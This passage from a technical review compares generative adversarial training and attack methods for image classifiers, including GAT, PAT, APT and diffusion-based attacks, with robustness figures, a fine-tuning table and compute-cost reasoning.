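GAT was much more robust than standard adversarial training to bending and recolouring, but less robust to PGD. AdvProp's clean accuracy was only 0.1 points lower than GAT's, which suggests that a gain of this size doesn't require a generator. PAT came closest to GAT in robustness. On the three attacks that neither method trained on (PGD, bending and recolouring), GAT averaged 46.5% and PAT 43.0%. The paper reports a wider gap, 42.1% against 36.5%, because PAT's average includes GAT's own attack. GAT has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, which is 17 points higher than PAT's.

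The 39.4% under PGD is surprising, because Lin and colleagues' latent-only classifiers had almost no robustness to that attack. The noise maps may explain this, since training on altered maps could teach the classifier to ignore some pixel noise. Training once with styles alone and once with noise maps alone would test this explanation. An attack that doesn't use gradients would check the 39.4% figure.

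DMAT's results under unfamiliar attacks come from a different dataset, so they aren't comparable with these.

### Changing the generator's weights as well

*Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) extends the search beyond the images that the generator already produces by adjusting the generator too. Its method, APT, uses StyleGAN-XL, a larger StyleGAN trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. As in *Pivotal Tuning*, APT first finds a latent code and then changes the generator's weights. Here the changes aim to match the photograph, make the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class, and make StyleGAN-XL's discriminators classify the image as real. The search ends when the image reaches a set distance from the photograph, measured by a mix of LPIPS and pixel error.

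The changes include removing the text from an airship or recolouring part of a crab. In a study with 25 people and 40 images, participants named the correct class for 90% of APT's images and 95% of the real photographs. They did so for only 12.5% of the images from Lin and colleagues' latent attack, which used the same StyleGAN-XL. Adjusting the generator's weights lets it stay close to the photograph, while changing only the latent code often turned the object into something else. The comparison depends on the radius of the latent attack, and a smaller radius would presumably have preserved more labels.

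APT reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for robustness to corruptions from 77.1% to 57.7%. PGD reduced it to 2.4%, so APT is a much weaker attack, but it finds different errors. Christensen and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on 50,000 altered training images and attacked it again:

| Fine-tuning images | Accuracy under APT | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 2.4% |
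| APT | 60.2% | 2.5% |
| PGD | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| APT, PGD and a third attack | 56.5% | 3.0% |

Fine-tuning on APT's images raised accuracy against the same attack by 2.5 points. With 3,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gain is probably real but small. Christensen and colleagues describe training on all three attacks as an improvement, but accuracy under APT fell by 1.2 points. They don't report clean accuracy after fine-tuning or a control with unaltered reconstructions, so the practical benefit is unclear.

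One APT attack takes about five minutes, so attacking 50,000 images would take about 174 days on a single processor, although the work can run in parallel. APT is therefore more useful for testing a classifier than for producing new training images at every step.

### Random changes at equal cost

Each update in Wong and Kolter's worst-case training on CIFAR-10, with seven search steps and a small generator, took roughly eight times as much computation as an update with random codes. Both classifiers trained for the same number of epochs, so a fairer test of the search would train the random-code classifier for eight times as many epochs, or train it on the worst of about eight random codes for each image. Either change could narrow the 12-point gap at radius 10.2.

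The difference in compute is greater with a diffusion model. DiffAttack's search needs at least 150 forward passes per image, whereas randomly altering the same partly noised image takes five. The compute used to find one example by search could therefore produce at least 30 random ones, which also remain usable as the classifier changes.

How much the search helps depends on how rare the errors are. If 5% of random changes fool the classifier, 30 independent draws include at least one error 79% of the time, and picking the worst draw works about as well as searching. If only one change in 1,000 fools it, 30 draws find an error just 3% of the time, and following the gradient has a clear advantage. A comparison with pixel attacks, such as the one in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias*, can't show how much the search improves on random draws, because pixel attacks and diffusion models produce different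 kinds of change.

Christensen and colleagues replaced StyleGAN-XL with a diffusion model in one version of APT. People named the correct class for 85% of the diffusion model's images, slightly less than for StyleGAN-XL's. This shows that a diffusion model can supply recognisable hard cases, but the researchers used the images only to test classifiers, so they did not measure how much a classifier would gain from training on them.
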